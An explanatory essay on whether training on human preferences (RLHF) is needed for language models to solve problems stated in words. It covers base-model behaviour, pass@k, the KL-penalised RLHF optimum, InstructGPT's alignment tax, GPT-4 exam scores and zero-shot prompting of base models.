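# Is Training on Human Preferences Necessary for Language Models to Solve Problems Described in Words?

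## The question and the terms it depends on

Large language models are programs that predict text, and developers build them in two stages. During pretraining, a model learns from a very large collection of web pages, books and code. During post-training, the developer shapes how it responds to people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's responses and their comparisons guide further training, became the best-known kind of post-training after OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 and made the result, InstructGPT, its default model in January 2022. ChatGPT followed later that year. The assistants that could attempt a problem stated in ordinary words were the ones trained this way, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that human preferences gave them the ability, because RLHF combines several components and the models had already learned a great deal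 before it began.

### What a base model does with a problem

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Pretraining adjusts the model to give high probability to the tokens that come next in its training text. Lambert (2026) estimates in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* that pretraining uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. A base model is a model that has been pretrained but not yet trained to act as an assistant.

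This procedure does not reward solving a problem as such. On the web, the text after a question may be an answer, another question, or a set of options to tick. A base model can produce any of these when given a described problem (one stated in ordinary language, with no solved examples).

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-3 a short Python function and asked what the list named C in it was for. GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, beginning with "to store the value of C[0]", but no answer. This is a sensible prediction, since the prompt looks like an exam question. When they asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments. The team chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour, so they don't show how often it happens in general,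 though the team reports that GPT-3 did answer the Python question about half the time. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 guesses how the text would continue if it were on some random webpage.

Researchers who tested base models knew this and worked around it. Lambert recounts in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that they put solved examples before the real question, typically five for MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge) and eight for GSM8K (grade-school mathematics). After these examples, the most likely continuation is an answer. Because of these examples, many published base-model scores also do not measure performance on described problems.

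Some newer base models answer questions without any tuning, which makes the distinction between base and tuned models less clear. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, and had another model judge whether each response tried to answer the question or just continued the text. Given only the question, DeepSeek-V3-Base tried to answer least often. The Llama and DeepSeek models tried more often when a template, a fixed text placed around the question, presented it as part of a conversation with an assistant. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models did so 100% of the time without a template. Liu and colleagues suspect that the Qwen developers had pretrained them on text that joined questions with their answers. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) had reported similar behavior in phi-1.5, a small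 Microsoft base model whose pretraining text included synthetic textbooks with exercises and answers. It followed simple instructions without any tuning, though it typically did not stop where it should have.

So a model is called a "base model" because of its stage of training, whatever its training text contained. This matters for any experiment that claims to do without human preferences, because those preferences still reach the base model indirectly if a chat assistant shaped by them wrote some of the pretraining text. Outsiders mostly cannot tell how much of the text came from such assistants.

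### Post-training and the three ingredients of RLHF

The simplest kind of post-training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good responses, written by people or by another model, and train the model to predict those responses token by token, as in pretraining.

Preference data record which of two or more responses to the same prompt a judge thought better. A person can often make that judgement about a response they could not have written.

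Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each response the model generates. Training then makes the high-scoring responses more probable. Nobody has to write example answers, but the model must sometimes generate a response worth rewarding. Liu and colleagues point out that if a base model cannot sample even one correct solution, a reward for correctness gives reinforcement learning no signal to learn from.

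In RLHF, the score comes from a reward model, a second model trained on human preference data to predict which response people would prefer. RLHF therefore combines reinforcement learning as the method, comparisons as the data, and humans as the source of those comparisons. An alternative to RLHF can drop one of these and keep the other two, as this table shows.

| Method | Reinforcement learning? | Comparisons as data? | Where the signal comes from |
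|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Yes | Yes | Human judges |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) on human data | No | Yes | Human judges |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | Yes | Yes | A language model acting as judge |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) | Yes | No | An automatic check, such as a matching answer or passing tests |
| SFT on human demonstrations | No | No | Human writers |

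DPO trains directly on preferred and rejected responses, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement-learning loop. If DPO succeeds with human data, that would show that reinforcement learning is dispensable, but not whether human preferences are. A success for RLVR would help answer that question, because people still write the problems and answer keys but no longer say which response they prefer.

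The AI feedback row is hard to classify. Lambert notes that much of the comparison data now comes from models, even in work called RLHF. If the judging model was itself trained with RLHF, human preferences still influence the new model through the judge's choices, even though people no longer make the comparisons.

The top row can also mislead. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors write demonstrations for an SFT stage before anyone compared outputs, so when an RLHF model beats its base model, the gap includes the effect of the demonstrations. Isolating the effect of the preferences requires comparing the RLHF model with the same model after SFT but before RLHF.

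### What "necessary" could mean

RLHF might help enormously and still be unnecessary, if something else helps as much. Evidence that RLHF works therefore does not show whether it is necessary. The evidence needed to show that depends on which claim is being tested.

If the claim is that language models can't solve any problem described in words without training on human preferences, it is hard to defend, at least for mathematics. A single base model that solves one such problem refutes it, and Liu and colleagues found that every base model they tested could reach correct answers to MATH questions within eight attempts, given a suitable template if the model needed one.

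A more interesting claim is that training on human preferences is needed for a model to succeed reliably on its first attempt from a plain description. This is much closer to what people care about, because a user types the problem once, in their own words, and reads one response. GPT-3 answered the Python question correctly only about half the time, which would not satisfy that user. Refuting the claim requires a model that reaches comparable first-attempt accuracy without human preference data and without relying on solved examples or an elaborate prompt.

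Another claim is that the best results on a given class of problems require training on human preferences. To refute it, a method without them must match or beat the strongest method that includes them. The answer can also differ between classes of problems. A program can check a sum, but no program can judge whether a letter to a grieving relative has the right tone, so a developer could reasonably drop human judges for sums and keep them for such letters.

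### Counting attempts

Two measures separate the claim that a model ever succeeds from the claim that it succeeds reliably. Pass@1 is accuracy on a single attempt. Pass@k, which researchers often call coverage, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

If a single attempt at a problem is correct with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, the expression in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025). A model that is right 2% of the time therefore has about an 18% chance of giving at least one correct response in ten attempts, and a little better than even odds in 35. In 128 attempts, the chance is about 92.5%, because 0.98^128 is about 0.075.

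Each attempt must be an independent draw from the same model on the same prompt, a condition that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states explicitly. Letting the model see its last failure before it tries again is a different experiment, because the attempts are no longer independent.

In practice p is unknown, and the standard estimate of pass@k comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's Codex model. The evaluator draws n attempts, with n at least as large as k, counts the c correct ones, and computes 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all failures. Averaging over problems gives the benchmark score. Putting the observed success rate c/n into the first formula is simpler, but the result is too low on average. Lambert points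 out that a higher temperature, which makes the model pick less probable tokens more often, can lower pass@1 and raise pass@100.

Two models with the same average pass@1 can have very different pass@128 scores, because the average doesn't show how successes are spread across problems. For example, two models could both score 2% at pass@1 on a hundred problems. If one has a 2% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, its pass@128 is about 92.5%. If the other always solves the same two problems and never any of the rest, its pass@128 is still 2%.

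A user has the 92.5% chance of success given by pass@k only if they can identify a correct attempt whenever there is one. The 128 attempts in the example contain between two and three correct responses on average, so a user who picks one at random has a 2% chance of getting a correct response. A programmer with a good set of tests can more or less identify the correct attempts, but a patient asking about a symptom can't.

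The model might do some of the sorting itself. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, build on the common observation that language models are often better at verifying a response than at producing a correct one. But a filter that makes mistakes recovers only part of the gap. Even checking against an answer key can overstate a model's ability. Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, warn that checking only the final answer gives credit to lucky attempts with flawed reasoning, which inflates pass@k.

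### Elicitation, sharpening and expansion

Elicitation means getting a model to use an ability it already has, either with a better prompt or through training. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, presents this as one way to think about RLHF, saying that the process "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out by prompting. OpenAI reasoned that the procedure had little room to teach anything new because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. This is some evidence for the elicitation view, but a small amount of training could still teach something important. Lambert holds a similar view of post-training in general and calls it the elicitation theory.

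Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, try to make the idea precise by asking how long the shortest program must be to reach a given score on a task when it can use the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. If a short program is enough, the model already contained most of the needed information. For some tasks, they found that a program of about 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. Pretraining made strong scores reachable, but typically only with programs of megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training greatly shortened the programs needed to reach the same scores. The measure counts the length of the finished program but not the work of finding it, so a short program may still have been hard to find.

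Sharpening is a claim about probabilities. Training sharpens a model when it makes correct answers that the model could already produce more likely, without widening the set of problems it can solve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) has a clean example. The researchers took 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, and got right after reinforcement learning. They then sampled the original model 64 times on each. Its average accuracy on a single sample was 23.5%, and within 64 samples it had solved all 29. (Huang and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for tilting a model towards the responses that the model itself rates highly. That helps only where its own ratings track correctness.)

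Even if training is "only sharpening", for a user who can't check the answers, raising a model's success rate on a problem from 2% to 90% makes nearly all the difference between a useless tool and a useful one.

Expansion, the stronger result, means that the trained model solves problems its starting model fails even with many attempts. The obvious test is to run the trained model on the problems the starting model never solved. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of RLVR, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained model 19. The trained model solved none of the ten problems the base model had failed, and it failed one the base model had solved. *What Broke & Why* acknowledges that thirty problems and a single training recipe are thin evidence.

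Other experiments have found the opposite. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems the base model had missed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, including problems from a benchmark outside the training data. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) tested whether a model that takes both images and text could navigate mazes. On the harder mazes, the base model's coverage stayed at exactly 0% up to 512 attempts, while the trained model reached roughly 10% on mazes with two turns. However, navigating mazes is quite different from solving problems described in words.

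The definition also depends on how many attempts count as "many." If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 256 independent attempts will all fail about 77% of the time, and the problem will look out of reach when success is only unlikely. If the model then solves it after training, that counts as expansion at 256 attempts but might have counted as sharpening at 10,000. This is one reason researchers still dispute what pass@k shows. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training can narrow the range of problems a model can solve early on and widen it later.

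## How RLHF works and what it did to measured problem solving

The standard RLHF procedure, which Ouyang and colleagues used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, fine-tunes a model on human demonstrations, trains a reward model on people's rankings of responses, and then uses reinforcement learning to increase the model's reward. People have to judge which response is better, but they don't need to know the correct answer to a problem. The effect on problem solving therefore depends on how often the preferred response is also correct.

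### From demonstrations to a reward model

About 40 contractors supplied the human data after taking a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they spotted harmful text. Most prompts came from customers trying out earlier InstructGPT models in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for testing its models. The contractors wrote the others, because the project needed plain instructions to start with and customers seldom gave GPT-3 any.

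Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 to reproduce the demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 prompts, going through the data 16 times. After one pass the model began to overfit, meaning it got worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, but further passes still raised the ratings people gave it. So even at this stage, predicting what contractors would write was a somewhat different goal from producing responses they liked.

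For the comparisons, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The reward model was a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters, or weights, altered to produce a single score for a prompt and response instead of the next token. The team found that training was unstable when the reward model was as large as the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

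A ranking says which response is better but not by how much. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, gets from one to the other by assuming that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, the chance is about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. The gap between the scores is the logarithm of the predicted odds that a person prefers A.

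Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of the loss, −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), over the pairs. If the preferred response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the loss is about 1.31, and training adjusts the model more strongly. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss, because the loss depends only on the difference between scores. The team chose the constant so that the contractors' demonstrations scored zero on average.

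The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6 ± 1.5% of comparisons. In a separate experiment, reward models trained on some contractors' choices predicted those contractors' choices 72.4% of the time and other contractors' choices 69.6% of the time. Both rates are close to the contractors' rate of agreement with one another. But because the contractors disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons, a reward model's score reflects at best the leanings of a fairly small group.

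### The objective and its optimum

In the reinforcement learning stage, the team used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The model generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes responses with better-than-expected scores more probable, in deliberately small steps. Training ran for 256,000 of these rounds.

A reward model is only an approximation, fitted to the kinds of responses that earlier models wrote. A language model that pursues its score without limit can drift into odd text that scores well and reads badly. The KL penalty discourages this by charging the model for moving away from where it started. For a given prompt, the training maximizes

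average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the probability the new model assigns to a response, and π_ref is the probability the starting model assigns to it. In RLHF, the starting model is the model after SFT. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the responses y that the new model generates. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02. In their tests, people gave poor ratings to models trained with β at 0 or 2, and the best values were about 0.01 to 0.02.

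This objective has an exact solution. The task is to choose a probability for every possible response so that the probabilities sum to one and the objective is as large as possible. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the answer in a few lines. Add a multiplier λ for the condition that the probabilities sum to one, differentiate with respect to π(y), and set the result to zero:

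r(y) − β × [log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1] + λ = 0

Only the reward and the two probabilities differ from one response to the next. Collecting everything else into a constant gives log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + constant. Taking exponentials then gives the optimum:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

So the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). *Learning When to Think* (2026) gives the constant Z as the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all responses. Dividing by Z only makes the probabilities add up to one.

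Setting a derivative to zero finds a candidate, which might not be the maximum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that the candidate is the maximum by rewriting the objective as β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and the candidate. Training cannot change β log Z, and the divergence is zero only when π equals the candidate, so every other π scores lower.

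The result is much older than language models. Physicists call it the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its use in control theory to Todorov (2007) and Kappen (2005), and says that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

Suppose a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 80%, so the odds of a right answer are 0.25. Suppose also that the rewards for the two answers differ by 1 and that β is 0.5. The formula then multiplies or divides the odds by exp(1/0.5), about 7.39, depending on which answer has the higher reward.

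If raters favour the right answer, the odds become 0.25 × 7.39, or about 1.85, and the model is right about 65% of the time. If raters favour the wrong answer, the odds become 0.25 / 7.39, or about 0.034, and the model is right about 3% of the time. The same calculation works for other starting points:

| Right before training | Right afterwards, if raters favour the right answer | Right afterwards, if raters favour the wrong answer |
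|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 12% |
| 20% | 65% | 3% |
| 2% | 13% | 0.3% |

Training stops at 65%, even though raters favour the right answer, because going further would add more to the penalty than to the reward. Suppose the right answer gets a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0. A model that always gave the right answer would get a reward of 1 and a penalty of about 0.80, for a total slightly below the 0.20 that the starting model gets with no penalty. At 65% the total is about 0.41, the most that any mixture of the two answers can reach.

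The RLHF objective has no term for correctness. Correct answers become more common to the extent that raters prefer them, and raters can prefer a convincing wrong answer. An answer with zero probability before training still has zero probability afterward, although it is disputed whether this limits trained models to their earlier abilities in practice.

InstructGPT used a much lighter penalty than the example, with β at 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 1 means that about 73% of raters favour one answer, while a gap of 0.04 means that they split 51 to 49. With InstructGPT's penalty, the smaller gap is enough to multiply the odds by the same 7.39. At the optimum, this barely detectable preference would raise the probability of the right answer from 20% to 65% if raters favoured it, or lower it to 3% if they didn't. Real training may not reach the optimum, and no reward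 model measures raters' preferences this precisely. Still, when the penalty is this light, which answer raters prefer can matter more than how strongly they prefer it.

### What raters preferred in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues measured success mainly by asking contractors which of two responses they preferred. The prompts came from customers whose data was not used in training. Raters preferred the responses of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85 ± 3% of the time. They even preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger.

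The 85% is partly due to the fact that the base model tends to continue a prompt instead of answering it. To allow for this, the team also gave GPT-3 a few-shot prompt, which places examples of the wanted behaviour before the real request. InstructGPT still won 71 ± 4% of the time. Two researchers had each spent an hour looking for good prompts, and the team used the one that the reward model scored highest. A longer search might have found a better prompt and narrowed the gap further.

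Both figures include the effect of the demonstrations. Against the team's own 175-billion-parameter SFT model, InstructGPT won 73.4 ± 2% of the time, so the comparisons and reinforcement learning together added a good deal that the demonstrations had not supplied. (Versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, two collections of standard language tasks rewritten as instructions, did worse than this SFT model.)

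Even this comparison doesn't measure the effect of the preferences alone. The SFT baseline was trained for 16 passes over the demonstrations, while reinforcement learning started from a model trained for two, with some pretraining text mixed in. The team also used the reward model to choose which version of the baseline to keep, so human comparisons slightly influenced the baseline too. These differences seem unlikely to account for a 73% win rate.

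The team checked two other explanations for this preference. Most of the test prompts were ones that customers had written for InstructGPT models, which might put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the team repeated the evaluation on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results did not change significantly. The team also checked whether only the contractors who supplied training data preferred InstructGPT, and found that contractors who had supplied none preferred it at about the same rate. The preference was therefore real and fairly general, at least among people hired in the same way.

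However, it is weak evidence about finding correct answers. Of the prompts in the comparison data, 45.6% asked for open-ended generation, such as a short story about a bear at the beach, and another 11.2% asked for brainstorming. For a story, preference is almost the only thing one can measure. Questions to answer from general knowledge made up 12.4% of the prompts, and questions to answer from a supplied text 2.6%. The team's categories did not include mathematics or programming. The team also generally told contractors to skip evaluations that needed expertise they lacked, which would tend to remove the hardest technical problems. Even when a prompt has a right answer, a preference measures correctness together with clarity, tone and completeness.

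The instructions to the contractors widened this gap. The team told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness when they compared responses to train the reward model, but reversed that order for the final evaluations.

One of the team's own examples shows a possible drawback. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could predict the result accurately, listed factors such as the ball's size and density, and offered several possible outcomes. The researchers note that the pumpkin would most likely explode. They suspect that InstructGPT hedged partly because they had told contractors to reward "epistemic humility", meaning openness about uncertainty, and the reward model had learned to favor it. InstructGPT's answer was still better than GPT-3's, which was that a pumpkin is a strong magnet.

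The Python question about the list named C is a similar case. GPT-3 responded with multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT gave a fluent explanation that the researchers note isn't quite correct. A rater would sensibly prefer the explanation because it at least attempts to answer the question. That preference rewards attempting the problem but does little to teach the model the difference between a nearly right explanation and a right one.

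The contractors came closest to checking correctness on tasks where the response should use only information in the prompt, such as summaries. They found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's responses to these tasks and 41% of GPT-3's. This is a large improvement in accuracy, but sticking to a supplied text is a narrower skill than working out an answer that the text doesn't contain.

### The alignment tax

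Standard tests with reference answers measure problem solving more directly, and the first RLHF models often did worse on them than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", a loss of performance on other tasks that comes from training a model to behave as people want.

The table below gives their scores for the 175-billion-parameter models without solved examples in the prompt. SQuAD consists of questions about a passage, including some that the passage doesn't answer. DROP questions require counting, comparing or arithmetic over a passage. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short description, and in RTE it decides whether a passage supports a conclusion. F1 and BLEU give partial credit for words shared with a reference answer or translation.

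| Test | GPT-3 | After SFT | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| RTE (% correct) | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |

Most of the fall on DROP happened during SFT, while most of the fall on SQuAD and translation happened during reinforcement learning. The RTE score rose by more than 13 points between SFT and RLHF, but the test has only 277 questions, so this is 37 more correct answers. RLHF left the model with lower scores than the base model on four of these five tests.

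Lower scores don't necessarily mean that the model had lost the ability to find the answers. One DROP question asks which age group in a city had the second most people, and the reference answer is "25 to 44". A full sentence containing those words gets roughly half marks because F1 penalises extra words, though contractors might well prefer the sentence. A lower F1 score could therefore mean that the model reads less accurately or that it gives longer answers. Scores on HellaSwag, where the model only chooses among given options, fell by much less. The prompts also favoured GPT-3 somewhat, since many ended with a label such as "Answer:", which makes an answer the natural continuation even without solved examples.

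To reduce the tax, the team mixed further pretraining into the reinforcement learning, so that each update also made the model slightly better at predicting ordinary pretraining text. Unless the team says otherwise, "InstructGPT" refers to the models trained this way. As the final column of the table shows, the HellaSwag score rose above GPT-3's, the SQuAD and translation scores recovered most of what they had lost, and the DROP score recovered little. When the prompt included solved examples, the recovery looked more complete, with SQuAD back at GPT-3's score of about 70 and DROP at 33.3, compared with GPT-3's 35.3. The added pretraining did not noticeably change how much contractors liked the responses.

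Raising the KL penalty might seem the simpler repair, because it holds the model closer to its starting point. In a test on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the team raised β to 2.0, 100 times its usual value, and measured the divergence from GPT-3 itself. The losses on SQuAD and DROP remained, and the reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty acts only on responses to the prompts used in reinforcement learning, and these looked little like SQuAD or DROP. Pretraining text covers far more ground. (With this text mixed in, the formula for the optimum no longer holds exactly, because the objective has an extra term.)

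Later work suggests that training a model hard towards any narrow target can damage its performance elsewhere, whether or not the target comes from human preferences. In *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023), average scores on a set of few-shot tests also fell after supervised fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) replaced the human-trained reward model with hand-designed rewards based on features such as a response's length and relevance. One version lowered scores on a collection of language tasks by about 12.3 points.

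Researchers have also found ways to reduce the tax, at least partly. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) measured it on two smaller open models, OpenLLaMA-3B and Mistral-7B, by comparing each model before and after RLHF, as the InstructGPT team had done. *FlipGuard* (2024) describes several later remedies, including averaging a model's weights from before and after RLHF and merging models trained on different portions of the data. Some researchers use "alignment tax" more broadly. *Back to Basics* (2024), for example, uses it to include a loss of fluency and variety in the responses, which a test of correct answers might not detect.

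### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

InstructGPT's tests mostly measured reading and language skills. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the GPT-4 base model with the model after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, which come closer to measuring problem solving. The exams included the LSAT for law school applicants, Advanced Placement (AP) exams for US high-school students, mathematics competitions, a bank of medical questions and three tests for sommeliers. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's performance on exams comes mainly from pretraining and that RLHF does not significantly affect it.

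Behind the nearly equal averages, individual scores moved a good deal. Thirteen rose and fifteen fell. These are the largest changes in each direction, along with the two calculus and mathematics exams that fell most:

| Exam (number of questions) | Base model | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry (60) | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| AMC 12 mathematics competition (25) | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| US chemistry olympiad, local section (60) | 51.7% | 63.3% |
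| GRE Quantitative (40) | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| AP Microeconomics (30) | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| AP Calculus BC (45) | 66.7% | 57.8% |
| SAT Math (58) | 91.4% | 86.2% |

These differences are easy to overinterpret. The 12-point gain on the AMC 12 is three questions, and the 13-point loss in microeconomics is four. When a model gets about two-thirds of a 60-question exam right, chance alone gives the difference between two separate runs a standard error of almost 9 points. There is also no clear pattern by subject. Scores rose on both chemistry exams, but in mathematics they rose on the AMC 12 and fell on the AMC 10, calculus and the SAT.

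The average gives a 25-question competition the same weight as the medical bank of 1,080 questions. Counting every question equally, the RLHF model got seven fewer right out of 3,338, so RLHF made almost no overall difference by either measure. The small drop came from the medical questions, where the model got 34 fewer right. It got 23 more right on the three sommelier exams combined.

But the way OpenAI prompted the models determines what this result can show. For each multiple-choice section, the prompt began with solved problems from a similar exam, each with an explanation and the answer. The sample prompt for AP Art History, headed "ANSWER KEY", has five questions with their options, each followed by a paragraph of reasoning and a line stating the correct letter. The new question is the sixth. The model writes an explanation, and OpenAI either takes the answer from it or, in some runs,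 has the model choose a letter afterward.

A base model that continues this document in the most natural way will reason about the question and choose an option. RLHF makes a model do much the same when a user just types a question, so the comparison removes much of the benefit RLHF might bring. The base model could answer exam questions about as well as the RLHF model once a good prompt had drawn out the ability. The comparison does not measure how often the base model would succeed on a described problem.

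The comparison also leaves out every question that requires a written answer. OpenAI explains that its method of sampling such answers probably benefits from a model's ability to follow instructions, which makes an even comparison difficult. Leaving these questions out is reasonable for a test of underlying knowledge, but they are the ones on which a user would notice the difference most, since a base model may know how to solve a problem and still fail to write the solution the question asks for.

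OpenAI also doesn't describe GPT-4's training in enough detail to separate the effects of demonstrations, human comparisons and reinforcement learning. For safety training, it added rewards from GPT-4 itself, which classified responses according to rules that people had written. An overall effect of zero could be the sum of a gain from one part of the training and a loss from another.

The two models did clearly differ in calibration. A model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives a probability of 70%, about 70% are correct. On a subset of MMLU, OpenAI found the base model highly calibrated and the RLHF model much less so. The formula for the optimum suggests a possible explanation, which OpenAI does not test. Training multiplies the odds of an answer according to its reward, and the resulting probability need not match how often that answer is right. The loss of calibration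 matters for problem solving because a user who can't check an answer might otherwise use the model's probabilities to decide whether to trust it.

The other clear difference favours RLHF. TruthfulQA is a test of 817 questions that invite wrong answers based on popular misconceptions and familiar sayings. One asks whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, and the proverb is the wrong answer. The GPT-4 base model did only slightly better on the test than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, while the RLHF version did far better. A model that imitates the web is likely to repeat what appears there often, so the most likely continuation differs from the correct answer in this case. Raters who know that the saying is false can steer the model towards the correct answer.

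InstructGPT's results suggest that such a gain comes from the human comparisons used to train the reward model. With six example questions and answers in the prompt, 25% of the largest GPT-3's responses were both true and informative, as were 27% of the SFT model's, so neither the examples nor the demonstrations had achieved much. After reinforcement learning on the reward model, the share was 75%, or 69% with pretraining text mixed in. But automatic judges produced these figures, and Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of TruthfulQA's creators, pointed out to Ouyang and colleagues that such scores overstated the gains. When people judged the responses, Ouyang's team describes the improvement over GPT-3 as small but significant. OpenAI did not check whether TruthfulQA questions were in GPT-4's RLHF training data.

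## Prompting and sampling an unmodified base model

The GPT-4 base model did about as well as the RLHF-trained version when the prompt included solved exam questions. Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so it is the simplest way to test the strongest claim, that a language model cannot solve problems described in words at all without training on human preferences.

In 2020, two years before InstructGPT, results from GPT-3 refuted the claim that language models need training on human preferences to solve problems described in words. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 on a range of tasks without giving it solved examples in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. It correctly answered 64.3% of the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia quiz, without looking anything up. On 374 analogy questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, it got 53.7% right, compared with an average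 of 57% for college applicants and 20% for guessing. It is harder to establish how reliably a base model can solve such problems and how much help it needs.

### Solved examples

The most likely continuation of a text depends on what kind of document the text seems to be. When Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the opening of a news story, it often treated the opening as a tweet and wrote replies to it. When they put three complete articles before the opening, it reliably wrote an article.

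The table gives some of GPT-3's scores, in per cent, with no examples in the prompt, with one, and with as many as the team chose to include (typically 10 to 100).

| Task | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Adding two four-digit numbers | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| Removing stray symbols from a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
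| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Examples in a prompt can show a model what an answer should look like, or they can teach it the task. On WebQuestions, examples nearly tripled GPT-3's score, although a few dozen of them can't contain many of the facts that the other questions ask for. Brown and colleagues suggest that the style of the questions or answers was unfamiliar to GPT-3, in which case the examples mostly showed it the form of an answer. The team invented the word puzzles, which probably seldom occur in web text, and GPT-3 could hardly solve them without examples, so the team concluded that it was learning them from the prompt. A high score on those puzzles is therefore not evidence that GPT-3 can solve a problem from its description, because the description alone was not enough.

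GPT-3 also did more than recall sums it had seen. The team searched the model's training text for 2,000 three-digit additions from the test and found only 17. The model's wrong answers often contained mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was attempting the calculation.

### "Let's think step by step"

Solved examples take effort to write and have to suit the problem. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replaced them with one sentence that works for many kinds of problem. They wrote the question, then "A: Let's think step by step", and let the model continue. They then added a second phrase, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and read off the number that followed. On the web, some reasoning usually follows a phrase like "Let's think step by step". Once the model has written an intermediate result, it can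 use that result to predict the next step, so it no longer has to produce the final answer all at once.

The paper's best-known result is a rise from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems. But that result comes from text-davinci-002, a model OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions. Base models score lower, as this table of per cent correct shows. The worked examples in the last column include the reasoning as well as the answer.

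| Model | Test | Question only | With "step by step" | With eight worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base) | MultiArith | 3.3 | 19.0 | 44.3 |
| text-davinci-001 (tuned) | MultiArith | 8.0 | 47.8 | 36.8 |
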